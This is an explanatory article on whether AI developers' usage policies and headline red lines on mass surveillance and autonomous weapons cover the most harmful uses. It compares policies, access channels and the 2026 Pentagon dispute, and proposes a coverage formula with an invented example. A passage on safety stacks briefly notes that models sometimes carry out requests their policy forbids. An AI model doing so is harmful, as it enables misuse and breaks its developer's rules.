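# Do AI usage policies' red lines cover the uses that cause most harm?

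## Usage policies, red lines and the channels through which models reach users

Companies that develop large AI models publish binding rules, called *usage policies* or acceptable use policies, on what people may do with them. These policies forbid some uses, such as writing malware or designing weapons, and often attach conditions to others, such as requiring a person to check a model's advice before it is used to decide a loan application. Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta (Llama and Muse) all have such policies.

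Developers publicly present a few of the prohibitions in their usage policies as non-negotiable, and these are their *headline red lines*. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic did this with their prohibitions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons in their dealings with the US Department of War (the Pentagon). Whether such lines cover the most harmful uses depends on what the rules forbid and on how a model reaches its user.

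### How a usage policy binds

Developers make their lists of forbidden uses binding by writing them into their terms of service or a model's licence, as Klyman explained in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*. A person who opens the Claude app accepts Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), a contract with the company that includes the usage policy. A business that builds software on a model enters a commercial agreement instead. Meta's terms for its API (the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model) are an agreement between the customer and Meta, according to the August 2026 version recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents. Downloadable models come with a licence. Anyone who uses Llama 3 agrees to Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, and xAI licenses its Grok 2 model for commercial use only to those who follow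 xAI's policy.

All of these rules govern the user. Developers use a separate *safety stack* of trained refusals, classifiers that flag or block requests, and human review to control what the model itself will do. The rules and the safety stack only partly overlap. Klyman noted that many developers train their models to be polite but do not forbid users from producing something rude. Anthropic warns that its filters may block a request that breaks no rule, and it lets some security and life-science customers apply for adjusted filters. Models also sometimes carry out requests that the policy forbids, in which case the user has still broken a contract.

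A usage policy is the developer's own set of rules, not a law, and the usual penalty for breaking it is losing access to the service. Anthropic bans erotic chats and OpenAI bans real-money gambling, though both are legal in many countries. Anthropic, Google and xAI also forbid anything that breaks applicable law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build on the models, but Klyman found nothing in it that requires developers to enforce those policies.

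### Anthropic's policy as an example

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026. Its core is a set of "universal usage standards", prohibitions that apply to every user and every use. They cover fifteen sections and 88 listed items, from nerve agents and ransomware to plagiarism and fake reviews.

The policy's bans on using Claude to design or test weapons, or to write software for targeting or fire control, are close to absolute. Other bans depend on permission. A security researcher may look for flaws in a computer system only if its owner has authorized the work. Tracking a person's location, communications or associations without their consent is a breach, whether live or through previously collected data. The surveillance section gives facial recognition, predictive policing and battlefield management as examples, but it allows fraud screening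 that account holders have agreed to, aggregated or anonymized analysis, and journalism.

Anthropic allows "high-risk" uses on certain conditions. These apply when Claude produces a recommendation about an individual in one of eleven areas: legal advice, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status or civil adjudication. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must review it before it reaches the individual or takes effect, and the individual must be told that AI played a part. Anthropic waives the review for some decisions that wholly favour the person, such as paying an insurance claim. It also exempts internal research and summaries that are not the final recommendation. An insurer whose staff decide claims after reading Claude's summaries may therefore fall outside the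 requirements, even if the summaries shape the decisions. Criminal justice is not among the eleven areas because the universal standards forbid using Claude to make or suggest decisions on whom to investigate, arrest or sentence.

Similar conditions apply to machines that act on the model's output without human approval and could hurt someone, such as delivery robots and drug pumps. A qualified operator must be able to stop the machine at any time. Limits on speed, force or dose must be built into the equipment or into a controller that works independently of the model.

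The remaining guidelines require public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI and products for minors to follow extra rules. They also make people who build or deploy AI agents (models that carry out tasks through tools and browsers) responsible for what the agents do.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which announced this version on October 8, described most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. Some rules are stricter and others looser than in the previous version, which took effect on September 15, 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counted fourteen universal sections in the old version. The new version adds a section on deceptive campaigns that use fake accounts, fabricated news outlets, and networks of websites that feed false corroboration to search engines and AI systems. Anthropic had already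 banned most of this under scattered headings. The weapons section now explicitly covers software, components and the arming of drones, as Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*. The conditions for machines are new, as is a ban on sustained and needless abuse of the models.

Other rules became looser. The ban on using personal profiles to target voters is gone. The 2025 version had already relaxed a broader ban on lobbying and campaign content. According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), that broader ban had hindered policy research and civic education. Automatically published news content is no longer on the high-risk list.

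Anthropic also changed its enforcement terms, as Rijo noticed. It used to reserve the right to act when it learned of a violation, and it may now act when it suspects one. The company says the revision draws on misuse it observed over the past year in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. That is a sensible way to revise a policy, though it bases the new wording on the misuse that Anthropic detected.

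### What the other developers prohibit

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, 2026. xAI's policy, dated August 14, 2026, now appears under the name SpaceXSI (2026). Google last modified its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) on December 17, 2024. The table compares these three policies with Anthropic's on five kinds of use.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI (SpaceXSI) |
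|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans design, production and testing of any weapon, including targeting software | Bans development, procurement and use, conventional weapons included | No clause names weapons; general bans on violence, terrorism and illegal goods | Bans developing biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons; conventional weapons not named |
| Surveillance | Bans tracking people without consent, live or from stored data, and building tools for it | Bans unauthorized monitoring and profiling, and real-time biometric identification in public | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent | No general clause; bans stalking, doxing, espionage and privacy violations |
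| Cyberattacks | Bans unauthorized intrusion, malware and denial-of-service attacks | Bans breaching or compromising others' systems | Bans malware, phishing and disruption of services | Bans hacking and phishing |
| Fraud | Bans scams, phishing, extortion and forged documents | Bans deceit, fraud, scams and impersonation | Bans frauds, scams and deceptive impersonation | Bans defrauding, scamming and forged documents |
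| Self-harm | Bans promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | Bans the same | Bans facilitating self-harm | Bans critically harming human life, the user's own included |

Meta attaches its rules to each generation of Llama. In 2024, Klyman listed Meta among the developers that explicitly banned content related to weapons and eating disorders, but not among those that restricted surveillance.

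The companies' rules on fraud and hacking are nearly the same. Their rules differ more on weapons and surveillance, the subjects of the best-known red lines. Asking a model to help design a conventional artillery shell would break an explicit rule at Anthropic and OpenAI. At Google and xAI, the case against the request would have to rest on a general clause about violence or harm to human life. Google also reserves the right to make exceptions when it judges that substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

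OpenAI forbids any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use that it has not reviewed and approved, and it can grant individual partners exceptions to other rules. A rule that appears in the table as a flat ban may therefore be negotiable for an approved partner.

### How few of the rules are red lines

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (February 28, 2026) names three red lines. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI added that Anthropic had stated the first two as its own red lines.

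Anthropic has two red lines, compared with 88 items in its universal standards. Neither company's red lines cover fraud, malware, child sexual abuse material or self-harm. The red lines are also narrower than the ordinary rules on the same subjects. Anthropic's policy forbids tracking even one person without consent, in any country, while the red line covers only surveillance that is both mass and domestic. The policy forbids designing any weapon, while the red line covers only fully autonomous ones. A customer on the standard terms could repeatedly break the surveillance and weapons sections without crossing a red line.

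The short lists record what was in dispute in negotiations with one customer, a military that may lawfully do many things a private user may not. It would be unfair to read them as everything the companies refuse to bargain over. Nobody was asking Anthropic to permit child abuse material, for example, so it was not in dispute. The lists matter more where a government contract replaces parts of the *full policy* (every prohibition and requirement in the document), because a red line may then be the main limit left on a subject.

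The wording of red lines can also change. OpenAI's later Principles for National Security Partnerships again list three kinds of use that the company will not support. They keep mass domestic surveillance, combine autonomous weapons and automated decisions into one item about high-stakes decisions without "appropriate human judgment and accountability", and add the evasion of legal obligations and oversight. Under these principles, a human need not approve every action of a weapon, provided that humans make informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the duration. OpenAI subjects targeting to closer scrutiny but does not rule it out. Its November usage policy incorporates the principles.

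### The channels

A *channel* is a route by which a model reaches its user. The simplest is the developer's own app or API. The user contracts with the developer, and every request passes through systems the developer controls, so the developer can inspect it. The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes using automated systems and human review to find misuse.

Many businesses rent a model through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google. Their contract is with the provider, which may add its own rules. Google Cloud (2026), for example, applies a separate acceptable use policy to customers and resellers. The provider runs the computers, so how much the model's developer can see depends on what the provider shares. Anthropic counts these customers among the people its policy covers, but this requires a contract term that applies the policy to them.

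Customers who buy access to a model through a reseller deal with the reseller, and the developer may see only requests from the reseller's account. OpenAI requires companies to get its approval before offering any service that gives third parties direct access to its models, but not merely for building a model into their own applications.

An *integrator* is a company that builds a developer's model into its own product. One example is Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to government agencies and other customers. The end user contracts with the integrator and may not know which model the product uses. The integrator knows its customers and what the product is for, while the developer may see requests without that context.

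Governments can also contract directly with a developer on terms that differ from its public policy, and the two sides then negotiate what the developer may see. OpenAI said publicly that its Pentagon deployment would run only in the cloud, use OpenAI's safety stack and involve security-cleared staff. Klyman had warned in 2024 that custom contracts put outsiders at a disadvantage, because regulators and the public may assume that the published policy governs a use when a private agreement does.

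Developers have the least oversight of models with downloadable weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. The user accepts a licence and then runs the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how it is used. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* gives an address for reporting violations, but this helps only if somebody else notices one.

The same act can therefore face different rules and enforcement depending on the channel. A swindler who writes phishing messages in ChatGPT breaks a binding rule on a system that OpenAI monitors, while one who uses a downloaded model may break a licence that nobody monitors. Such cases can be compared by their *exposure*, the harm expected from one type of use through one channel over a set period, counting both how often the use occurs and how severe its effects are. Phishing through a chatbot app and phishing with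 downloaded weights are separate exposures. What share of total exposure falls under a headline red line, under the full policy, and under rules that both bind the customer and are enforced?

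## Three views of what red lines achieve

People disagree about how large that share is and whether it is the right thing to measure. Anthropic and OpenAI hold that a few narrow red lines prevent the most serious uses and that the full policy deals with the rest. Critics reply that the lines forbid uses that customers have little interest in, while the harm comes from uses the companies allow. Pentagon officials object to the lines themselves because they do not think a private company should set limits for an elected government.

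### The developers: a few lines for the gravest uses

In February 2026 the Pentagon was demanding that its AI suppliers accept *any lawful use*, a contract standard that lets a government use a model for whatever the law permits. Anthropic refused, and its chief executive explained why on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Claude already helped the military with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and Amodei agreed that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic would refuse only two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, each for a different reason.

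The red line on surveillance is based on democratic values. US agencies may buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a model can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and for huge numbers of people. Amodei argued that where such surveillance is legal, that is only because the law has not caught up with what AI can do.

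The red line on weapons exists mainly because current models are unreliable. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy, and said even fully autonomous ones, which select and attack targets with no human involved, "may prove critical" one day. But he considered current models too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons, and said the Pentagon had not taken up Anthropic's offer of joint research on the problem. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, from the following day, he dwelt on a second worry. Armies rely on soldiers to use common sense, he said, but a force of ten million drones controlled by one person or a small group would include nobody who could refuse an order.

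When Jacobine (2026) reposted the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, a commenter called quinn described the surveillance line as a moral one and the weapons line as "not wrong but early", and expected Anthropic to power such weapons once the models were good enough. That reading leaves out the worry about oversight, which better models would not remove. Jacobine took this worry further than Amodei had, arguing that would-be dictators have always had to reckon with soldiers who might refuse to shoot their fellow citizens, and that autonomous weapons would remove that check. If so, the result could be very hard to reverse, which is a good reason to give this use its own red line rather than judge it case by case.

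An Anthropic spokesperson said that any use of Claude, in business or government, had to comply with the usage policy, so the policy also applied to uses short of the red lines. Amodei told CBS News that Anthropic accepted "98% or 99%" of the uses the Pentagon wanted and that, to its knowledge, nobody in the field had run into either of the two exceptions. These percentages don't measure harm. The remaining 1% or 2% of uses could account for most of the risk if they are as grave as Amodei believes, or for almost none of it if nobody attempts them.

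OpenAI focuses more on how to enforce bans than on which uses to forbid. It said that other labs had reduced or removed their technical guardrails in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It considers its own approach more protective because it combines cloud-only deployment, cleared staff and a safety stack with classifiers it can update. The cloud limit matters most for weapons. OpenAI reasons that customers with only cloud access cannot build fully autonomous weapons, because those need a model running on the device itself. The cloud limit does not prevent surveillance, which runs on servers, so OpenAI relies on its classifiers, its staff, the contract and the law to enforce that red line.

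Even for weapons, the argument covers only full autonomy. A model in the cloud can still rank targets for a weapon that a person fires. OpenAI's red line rules out using its technology to "direct" autonomous weapons. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, drew attention to that verb in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, and expected the company to accept its models as other parts of such a system. OpenAI's downloadable models were already part of a Pentagon drone-swarm trial, where they were meant to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, and the cloud safeguards do not apply to those models.

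### The critics: harm from permitted uses

Shoker also thought Anthropic's demand was close to existing US policy, because a Pentagon directive already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgement" over autonomous weapons. The developers' own remarks give her view some support. OpenAI reported that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning any, and Amodei said that nobody had run into his exceptions. Both companies meant this as reassurance, but a critic can take it as evidence that the red lines forbid things the Pentagon was not going to do anyway.

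Observers explain the Pentagon's fight to remove the red lines in different ways. Shoker suggested that the two sides may have misunderstood each other, that officials may have taken any refusal as an affront to their authority, or that the two sides disagreed about how much human judgment a weapon needs. In Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, considered an official's complaint that the lines left a large grey area. He said the generous interpretation is that nobody can define surveillance in the age of AI, and the pessimistic one is that officials want the forbidden uses but would rather not say so. If the pessimistic interpretation is right, the lines were blocking something the Pentagon wanted to do. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward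 Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) was closer to the pessimistic view and treated the rejection of the lines as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

The critics' larger claim is about *permitted-use harm*, the harm from uses a policy allows. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) called the red lines "a remarkably low bar" that diverts attention from decision-support systems, which help people find, rank and check targets. These systems do not cross a line against fully autonomous weapons because a person approves each strike.

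Shoker and Dorsey argued that the approval can become nominal. The tools produce targets faster than people can examine them, and some Israeli soldiers reportedly had 20 seconds to validate one. The output looks authoritative, so people defer to it. The tools also reduce a judgment that depends on context to a score or threshold, which narrows what a commander considers. These problems make it harder to meet duties under the law of war, such as distinguishing civilians from fighters and taking precautions to spare them.

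In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice (a law and policy institute), Toh and Ayoub (2026) likewise warned that errors could lead to attacks on civilians even with humans in the loop. They added that Congress and the public often cannot find out which systems the Pentagon has adopted or how well they work, and that the Pentagon has cut back its own testing and its work on civilian harm. Four civil-society groups argued in a brief filed in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government that a dispute about full autonomy overlooks the harm from semi-autonomous uses, according to the Abolitionist Law Center's *Investigating Domestic Conduct Fueling War Crimes Abroad* (2026).

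Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, makes the sharpest version of this criticism. She called Anthropic's position "safety theater". Often only one person separates a decision-support tool from an autonomous weapon, and that person is prone to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's answer too readily. Khlaaf argued that if Anthropic admits its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they must also be too unreliable for decision support.

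This does not quite follow, because reviewers may catch some of the model's errors. If a model wrongly marks five targets in every hundred, all five are struck when there is no reviewer or the reviewer approves everything, but only one is struck when the reviewer catches four. Khlaaf is right if reviewers catch almost nothing, and Amodei's distinction holds if they catch most errors. Shoker and Dorsey pointed out that the companies' tests do not adequately measure how many errors reviewers catch, because the tests rarely put people under the time pressure and hierarchy of a military operation. The number of strikes also matters. If the model lets an army strike ten times as many targets and reviewers catch four errors in five, the army still makes twice as many wrong strikes as it would have made at the old pace with the same model and no reviewer.

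The surveillance line also worried people because of its scope. On the forum, a commenter called PabloAMC, who is not American, asked whether Anthropic thought mass surveillance of non-Americans was fine. Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence, and his appeal to democratic values gives some reason to treat domestic and foreign surveillance differently, since a government that watches its own voters can interfere with the elections meant to hold it to account. That argument offers little reassurance to people in other countries, whom the line does not cover.

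The Federation of American Scientists argues in *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) that red lines matter if enforceable technical and contractual safeguards back them, and otherwise "function primarily as signaling". OpenAI could accept that standard, since it claims to meet it, but that claim has to be judged on evidence.

### Decoupling

Sociologists studied rules of this kind long before AI companies wrote any. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*, argued that organisations maintain formal structures that may do little for their work because those structures give them legitimacy. An organisation that adopts the departments and procedures society expects finds it easier to attract money and trust.

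But such procedures often get in the way of the work, so strict enforcement would hamper the organisation, and close inspection would put its failures on record. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations deal with this by *decoupling*, or separating, their formal rules from their daily activities. These organisations keep goals vague, leave the work to professionals whom managers do not watch closely, and inspect as little as possible. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. People inside and outside the organisation help maintain this separation by assuming good faith and overlooking anomalies.

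Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two forms of decoupling. In *policy–practice decoupling*, an organisation adopts a rule but does not follow it. In *means–ends decoupling*, it follows the rule, but the rule does little to achieve its purpose. They argued that most research had focused on the first form, although the second had become more common and did more damage. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, found both among 200 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, 93 of which had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some charities never put their plans into practice, while others made planning a routine that had little to do with their mission.

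A red line can fail because nobody enforces it or because following it doesn't prevent the harm. A developer might forbid mass surveillance but never check what its customers do. A military might follow a rule that officers must approve every strike, but if each officer has only twenty seconds to decide, the rule may protect nobody. Better monitoring would help with the first problem but not the second, and could even make the second worse. Auditors can easily check that a human pressed a button, so a developer that wants a verifiable rule may require only that, and not that the human had time to think.

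Researchers have begun to apply the idea to AI companies. Critics use the term *ethics washing* for promoting an image of responsibility for the sake of reputation. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, attributes the problem to the failure to put principles into practice, not to publishing them. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that growing regulatory pressure produces more visible committees and audits without a matching gain in control over what organisations deploy, but leaves this for others to test.

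Decoupling would explain an empty red line, but it does not show that Anthropic's red lines are empty. Anthropic kept them when the Pentagon threatened to declare it a supply chain risk, a label the US had reserved for foreign adversaries, and the Pentagon then carried out the threat. In the CBS News interview, Amodei said the Pentagon had sent wording that appeared to accept both lines but contained phrases such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate". A company that cared only about appearances could have signed. Anthropic may have gained enough goodwill among other customers and its own staff to make the refusal worthwhile, but the label was a heavy penalty to accept for goodwill. The episode is better evidence that Anthropic is committed to its red lines than that they prevent much harm.

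### The Pentagon: limits belong to law

The Pentagon's main objection to the red lines is that nobody elected the companies that write them, and this would apply even if the red lines covered every serious harm. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told reporters in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) that Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations, so a company that adds its own restrictions is making public policy. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), on a presidential memorandum of June 2026, traces accountability from soldiers up the ranks to the President, who answers to the voters. On this view, the questions that matter are what the law forbids and whether commanders obey it, rather than how much harm a private policy covers.

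Michael said he wanted guardrails, but ones "tuned for military applications". He thought existing rules were enough and said that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing". The Pentagon told CBS News that federal law already bars mass surveillance of Americans and that its internal policies already restrict fully autonomous weapons, so it saw no need to put either limit in writing.

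He also had practical objections. Anthropic was willing to discuss exceptions, but Michael told Pirate Wires that he could not list every exception in advance for a department of three million people. He said some threats, such as a drone swarm heading for a base, move too fast for human approval. SecurityWeek reported another of his examples, a laser that shoots down drones automatically while soldiers sleep. Anthropic repeated in response that it had never objected to particular operations, but it did not address the laser example.

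The possibility of a refusal in the middle of an operation seems to have alarmed Michael most. After the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in it. Anthropic called the inquiry routine, but Michael took it as a warning. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026), he said he had imagined a guardrail stopping the software during the next such fight and putting troops at risk. The June memorandum addresses this fear by directing agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify a system that American forces depend on. OpenAI's promise to keep updating its classifiers may conflict with that directive, since a stricter classifier could count as a modification.

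The usual reply is that the law lags behind the technology. Amodei's example of commercial data supports this strongly, because the government can use such data for surveillance without breaking any rule. He agreed in the interview that Congress should settle the matter and that a private company and the Pentagon could not argue over it indefinitely. But Congress is slow, and developers see the new capabilities first. The interviewer objected that if AI keeps speeding up, the law will never catch up. Amodei answered that the problems are few, so Congress has to catch up only once.

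Existing laws have also failed to restrain the government before. The surveillance statutes that OpenAI's contract cites predate Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, as Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* pointed out, and did not stop the government from collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Shoker gave two other examples of officials stretching the law: the Bush administration's memos on torture and the Obama administration's practice of leaving certain civilians out of its counts of drone-strike casualties. Internal policies are even easier to change. The June memorandum orders a new directive on autonomy in weapons, so the executive branch is rewriting one of the safeguards the Pentagon had pointed to.

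None of this shows that a company is the right body to fill the gap. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) calls company limits essential while meaningful legal and oversight mechanisms are missing, which makes them a stopgap. Amodei also made a commercial defence, that a company may decide what to sell and a dissatisfied buyer can go elsewhere. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) likewise observes that sellers of technology very often restrict its use.

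The commercial defence was weaker in February than it sounds. Claude was the first large language model on the military's classified networks, and Amodei said officers had told him that losing it would set them back six months, a year or longer. A refusal by a supplier in that position comes closer to the "veto power" that the administration accused Anthropic of seeking. By May, according to the White House, the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. With these alternatives, one company's refusal constrains the military less and therefore gives the public less protection.

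The Pentagon's critics largely agree with Michael that a chief executive should not set the rules of war. In remarks to The Intercept that the AI Now Institute reposted, Khlaaf called it a "subversion of democratic processes" to let AI labs rule on life-or-death risks, and she wanted independent assessment. Toh and Mullins (2026) argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the government should rebuild its own capacity to develop and oversee military AI so that it no longer has to depend on companies for it. All three are much less willing than Michael to leave the military to check itself.

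OpenAI announced much the same red lines within days and the Pentagon accepted them, which is a puzzle for the democratic argument. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* found the difference in treatment hard to explain. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI's contract ties its limits to existing law, so the company is not claiming to add any of its own. The democratic argument also concerns only what an elected government may lawfully do, so it gives no reason to object when a developer forbids fraud or malware.

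### Four questions of fact

The disagreement is partly about who should have the authority to set the limits, which measuring harm can't settle. Much of the rest depends on evidence about which uses cause the harm. The developers are right only if the gravest harms fall under the red lines and most of the others fall under the full policy, while the critics are right only if a large part of the harm comes from uses that both the red lines and the full policy allow. It also matters who has to follow the rules, because a prohibition in Anthropic's policy does little good if an agency that gets Claude through Palantir never had to accept it.

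The Pentagon's assurance that the law already excludes both disputed uses depends on what governments may do under their contracts and on what they have done with the models so far. Finally, OpenAI's whole case and Amodei's remark that nobody had run into the limits both depend on the companies being able to see breaches. A company that can't see into a classified network would have no violations to report, even if some had occurred.

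## How to calculate the share of harm a policy covers

The answers to those questions make it possible to calculate *coverage*, the share of total exposure that falls under a prohibition. One can calculate it separately for the headline red lines, the full policy, the rules that bind the customer and the rules that someone enforces. The method below is this reference's own proposal. Earlier researchers mostly counted how many kinds of use a policy forbids, which gives a ban on plagiarism the same weight as a ban on ransomware.

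### The formula

The analyst draws a grid with a row for each type of harm, such as fraud or surveillance, and a column for each channel. Every cell then stands for one type of harm through one channel, and it needs four estimates:

- *E* is the cell's exposure, estimated as if nobody enforced the rules.
- *P* is the share of that exposure that the policy's text prohibits.
- *B* is the share of the prohibited exposure that comes from customers whom the rule binds.
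- *S* is the share of the harm from their breaches that enforcement would stop.

Coverage = sum of (*E* × *P* × *B* × *S*) over all cells ÷ sum of *E* over all cells

For the headline red lines, *P* includes only what they prohibit. Setting *B* and *S* to 1 everywhere gives the coverage of the text alone, and setting only *S* to 1 gives the coverage of the rules that bind. The factors are multiplied, so a rule that binds nobody adds nothing to coverage, however strict it is.

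Exposure is the hardest of the four to estimate. Incident records show the harm that got past the safeguards, so the analyst has to add back the harm they stopped. If a developer stops half of the attempted fraud in its app and 10 units of harm still occur, the exposure is 20. Only the harm that the model adds should count. If a swindler would have stolen $100,000 without a chatbot and steals $120,000 with one, the exposure is $20,000.

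*B* depends on contracts. For cloud customers, it usually depends on whether there is a *flow-down* term, which requires the cloud provider to pass the developer's rules on to them. A *government exception*, a contract that changes the usage policy for a particular government customer, can reduce *B* to zero for any use it permits.

*S* is a share of harm, which can differ a lot from a share of cases. If a classifier catches 90% of scammers but misses the most skilled 10%, who steal more than the others would have stolen combined, *S* is below one half.

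### A worked example

In this example, a model has a total exposure of 100 units, with all figures invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Fraud and hacking cause 40 units of harm, 20 through the developer's own app and API and 20 through clouds and resellers. Surveillance and military targeting cause another 40, 10 through clouds and 30 through government contracts. The last 20 are harm to users in ordinary conversation, such as a lonely person's growing dependence on a chatbot, with 15 through the app and API and 5 through clouds.

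The headline red lines cover a quarter of surveillance and targeting. The full policy bans all surveillance and targeting, along with fraud and hacking, but it has no rule against ordinary conversation with the model. The government then negotiates an exception that leaves it bound only by the headline red lines. Enforcement prevents 50% of the harm from breaches in the direct channel, 20% in the cloud channel and 10% in the government channel.

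| Harm and channel | Exposure | Headline red lines | Full policy | Binding rules | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and hacking, direct | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Fraud and hacking, clouds and resellers | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Surveillance and targeting, clouds | 10 | 2.5 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Surveillance and targeting, government | 30 | 7.5 | 30 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary conversation, direct | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
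| Ordinary conversation, clouds | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 80 | 57.5 | 16.75 |

The same policy therefore covers 10%, 80%, 57.5% or 16.75% of the harm, depending on how one defines coverage. Both a developer who advertised the 80% and a critic who cited the 10% would be telling the truth.

The grid also helps to find which changes would matter. In this example, better monitoring of the government channel alone would achieve little because the exception leaves so little to enforce. Raising the share stopped there from 10% to 50% would add only 3 points to enforced coverage. Ending the exception without better monitoring would add 2.25 points. Doing both would add 14.25 points, since the rules would then apply to all 30 units and enforcement would stop half of them.

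In the example, permitted uses cause 42.5 units of harm, 20 from ordinary conversation and 22.5 from uses the exception allows. A developer may still reduce this harm by other means, such as training the model to notice when a user is in distress. Coverage measures only the effect of the rules, so it doesn't count those reductions.

### Giving more weight to the gravest harms

Developers defend short lists of red lines on the ground that they address the gravest uses, and a simple total may give those uses too little weight. If each unit of harm behind the headline lines counts tenfold, those 10 units become 100 while the other 90 stay the same. The change in weighting alone raises the share the headline lines cover from 10% to about 53% (100 of 190).

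Exposure already includes severity, so an extra weight is justified only for something the exposure estimate left out, and the best candidate is permanence. Fraud victims can sometimes recover their money, but a government that no longer depends on soldiers' obedience might be impossible to remove. If the exposure figures already account for permanence, multiplying them by ten to reflect it would count it twice.

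One can calculate how large the weight would have to be for the headline lines to cover half of all harm, instead of choosing a weight in advance. In the example, it is nine. The dispute between developers and critics then narrows to whether a unit of the harm behind the red lines is nine times as bad as it appears in the exposure figures.

The tenfold weight also lowers enforced coverage, from 16.75% to about 14.7%, because the harm given extra weight is in the cloud and government channels, where enforcement is weakest. Detecting breaches therefore matters more when the harm behind the red lines is graver.

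Researchers who study AI harm have no agreed scale of severity. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, avoids exact values by ranking severities from lowest to highest. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) used an index based on such a ranking to compare how strongly each type of harm is concentrated at the severe end of the scale. The results depended on which harms were included. Malicious content came top for direct and indirect harms, but financial harm came top for harms that raters had to infer. A ranking is also not enough to calculate the share of harm a policy covers, because that share depends on how much worse one harm is than another. For example, ranking mass surveillance above phishing doesn't show whether it is twice as bad or two hundred times as bad.

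### Earlier counts of what policies prohibit

Klyman's 2024 study compared the policies of 30 developers. Klyman read each policy line by line and listed every distinct use that any of them prohibited, which came to 127 categories. In a second pass, Klyman gave each developer a 1 for every category its policy named in nearly identical language and a 0 for the rest.

The policies named misinformation and harassment most often, with 26 naming each. Twenty-one named child sexual abuse material or other harm to children. Only seven named weapons, and only seven named surveillance, the two subjects that later became red lines. Klyman thought that because more policies named misinformation than child abuse, some developers were responding more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm. If so, any overlap between the prohibited uses and the most harmful ones may be accidental.

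A policy that prohibits more uses is not necessarily stronger. Developers of downloadable models prohibited 24.5 uses on average, compared with 20 for developers that keep their models on their own systems. One of Klyman's explanations is that developers lose little by prohibiting a use when they cannot enforce the prohibition against individual users anyway. In the formula, a policy with many unenforceable prohibitions has a high *P* and an *S* close to zero.

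*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* added laws and other government documents to the comparison. It drew 314 categories of risk from 16 company policies and eight government ones, and grouped them under 45 headings. It then scored each developer on the share of the 45 headings that its policies addressed, giving half a mark for a mention without detail. DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI scored above 70%.

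The government documents included risks that companies had overlooked. No company policy mentioned disempowering workers, for example through undue surveillance by their employers, although a 2023 US executive order did. A list compiled only from company policies, like Klyman's, omits any harm that every company has left out, so scores based on it will tend to overstate how much harm the policies cover.

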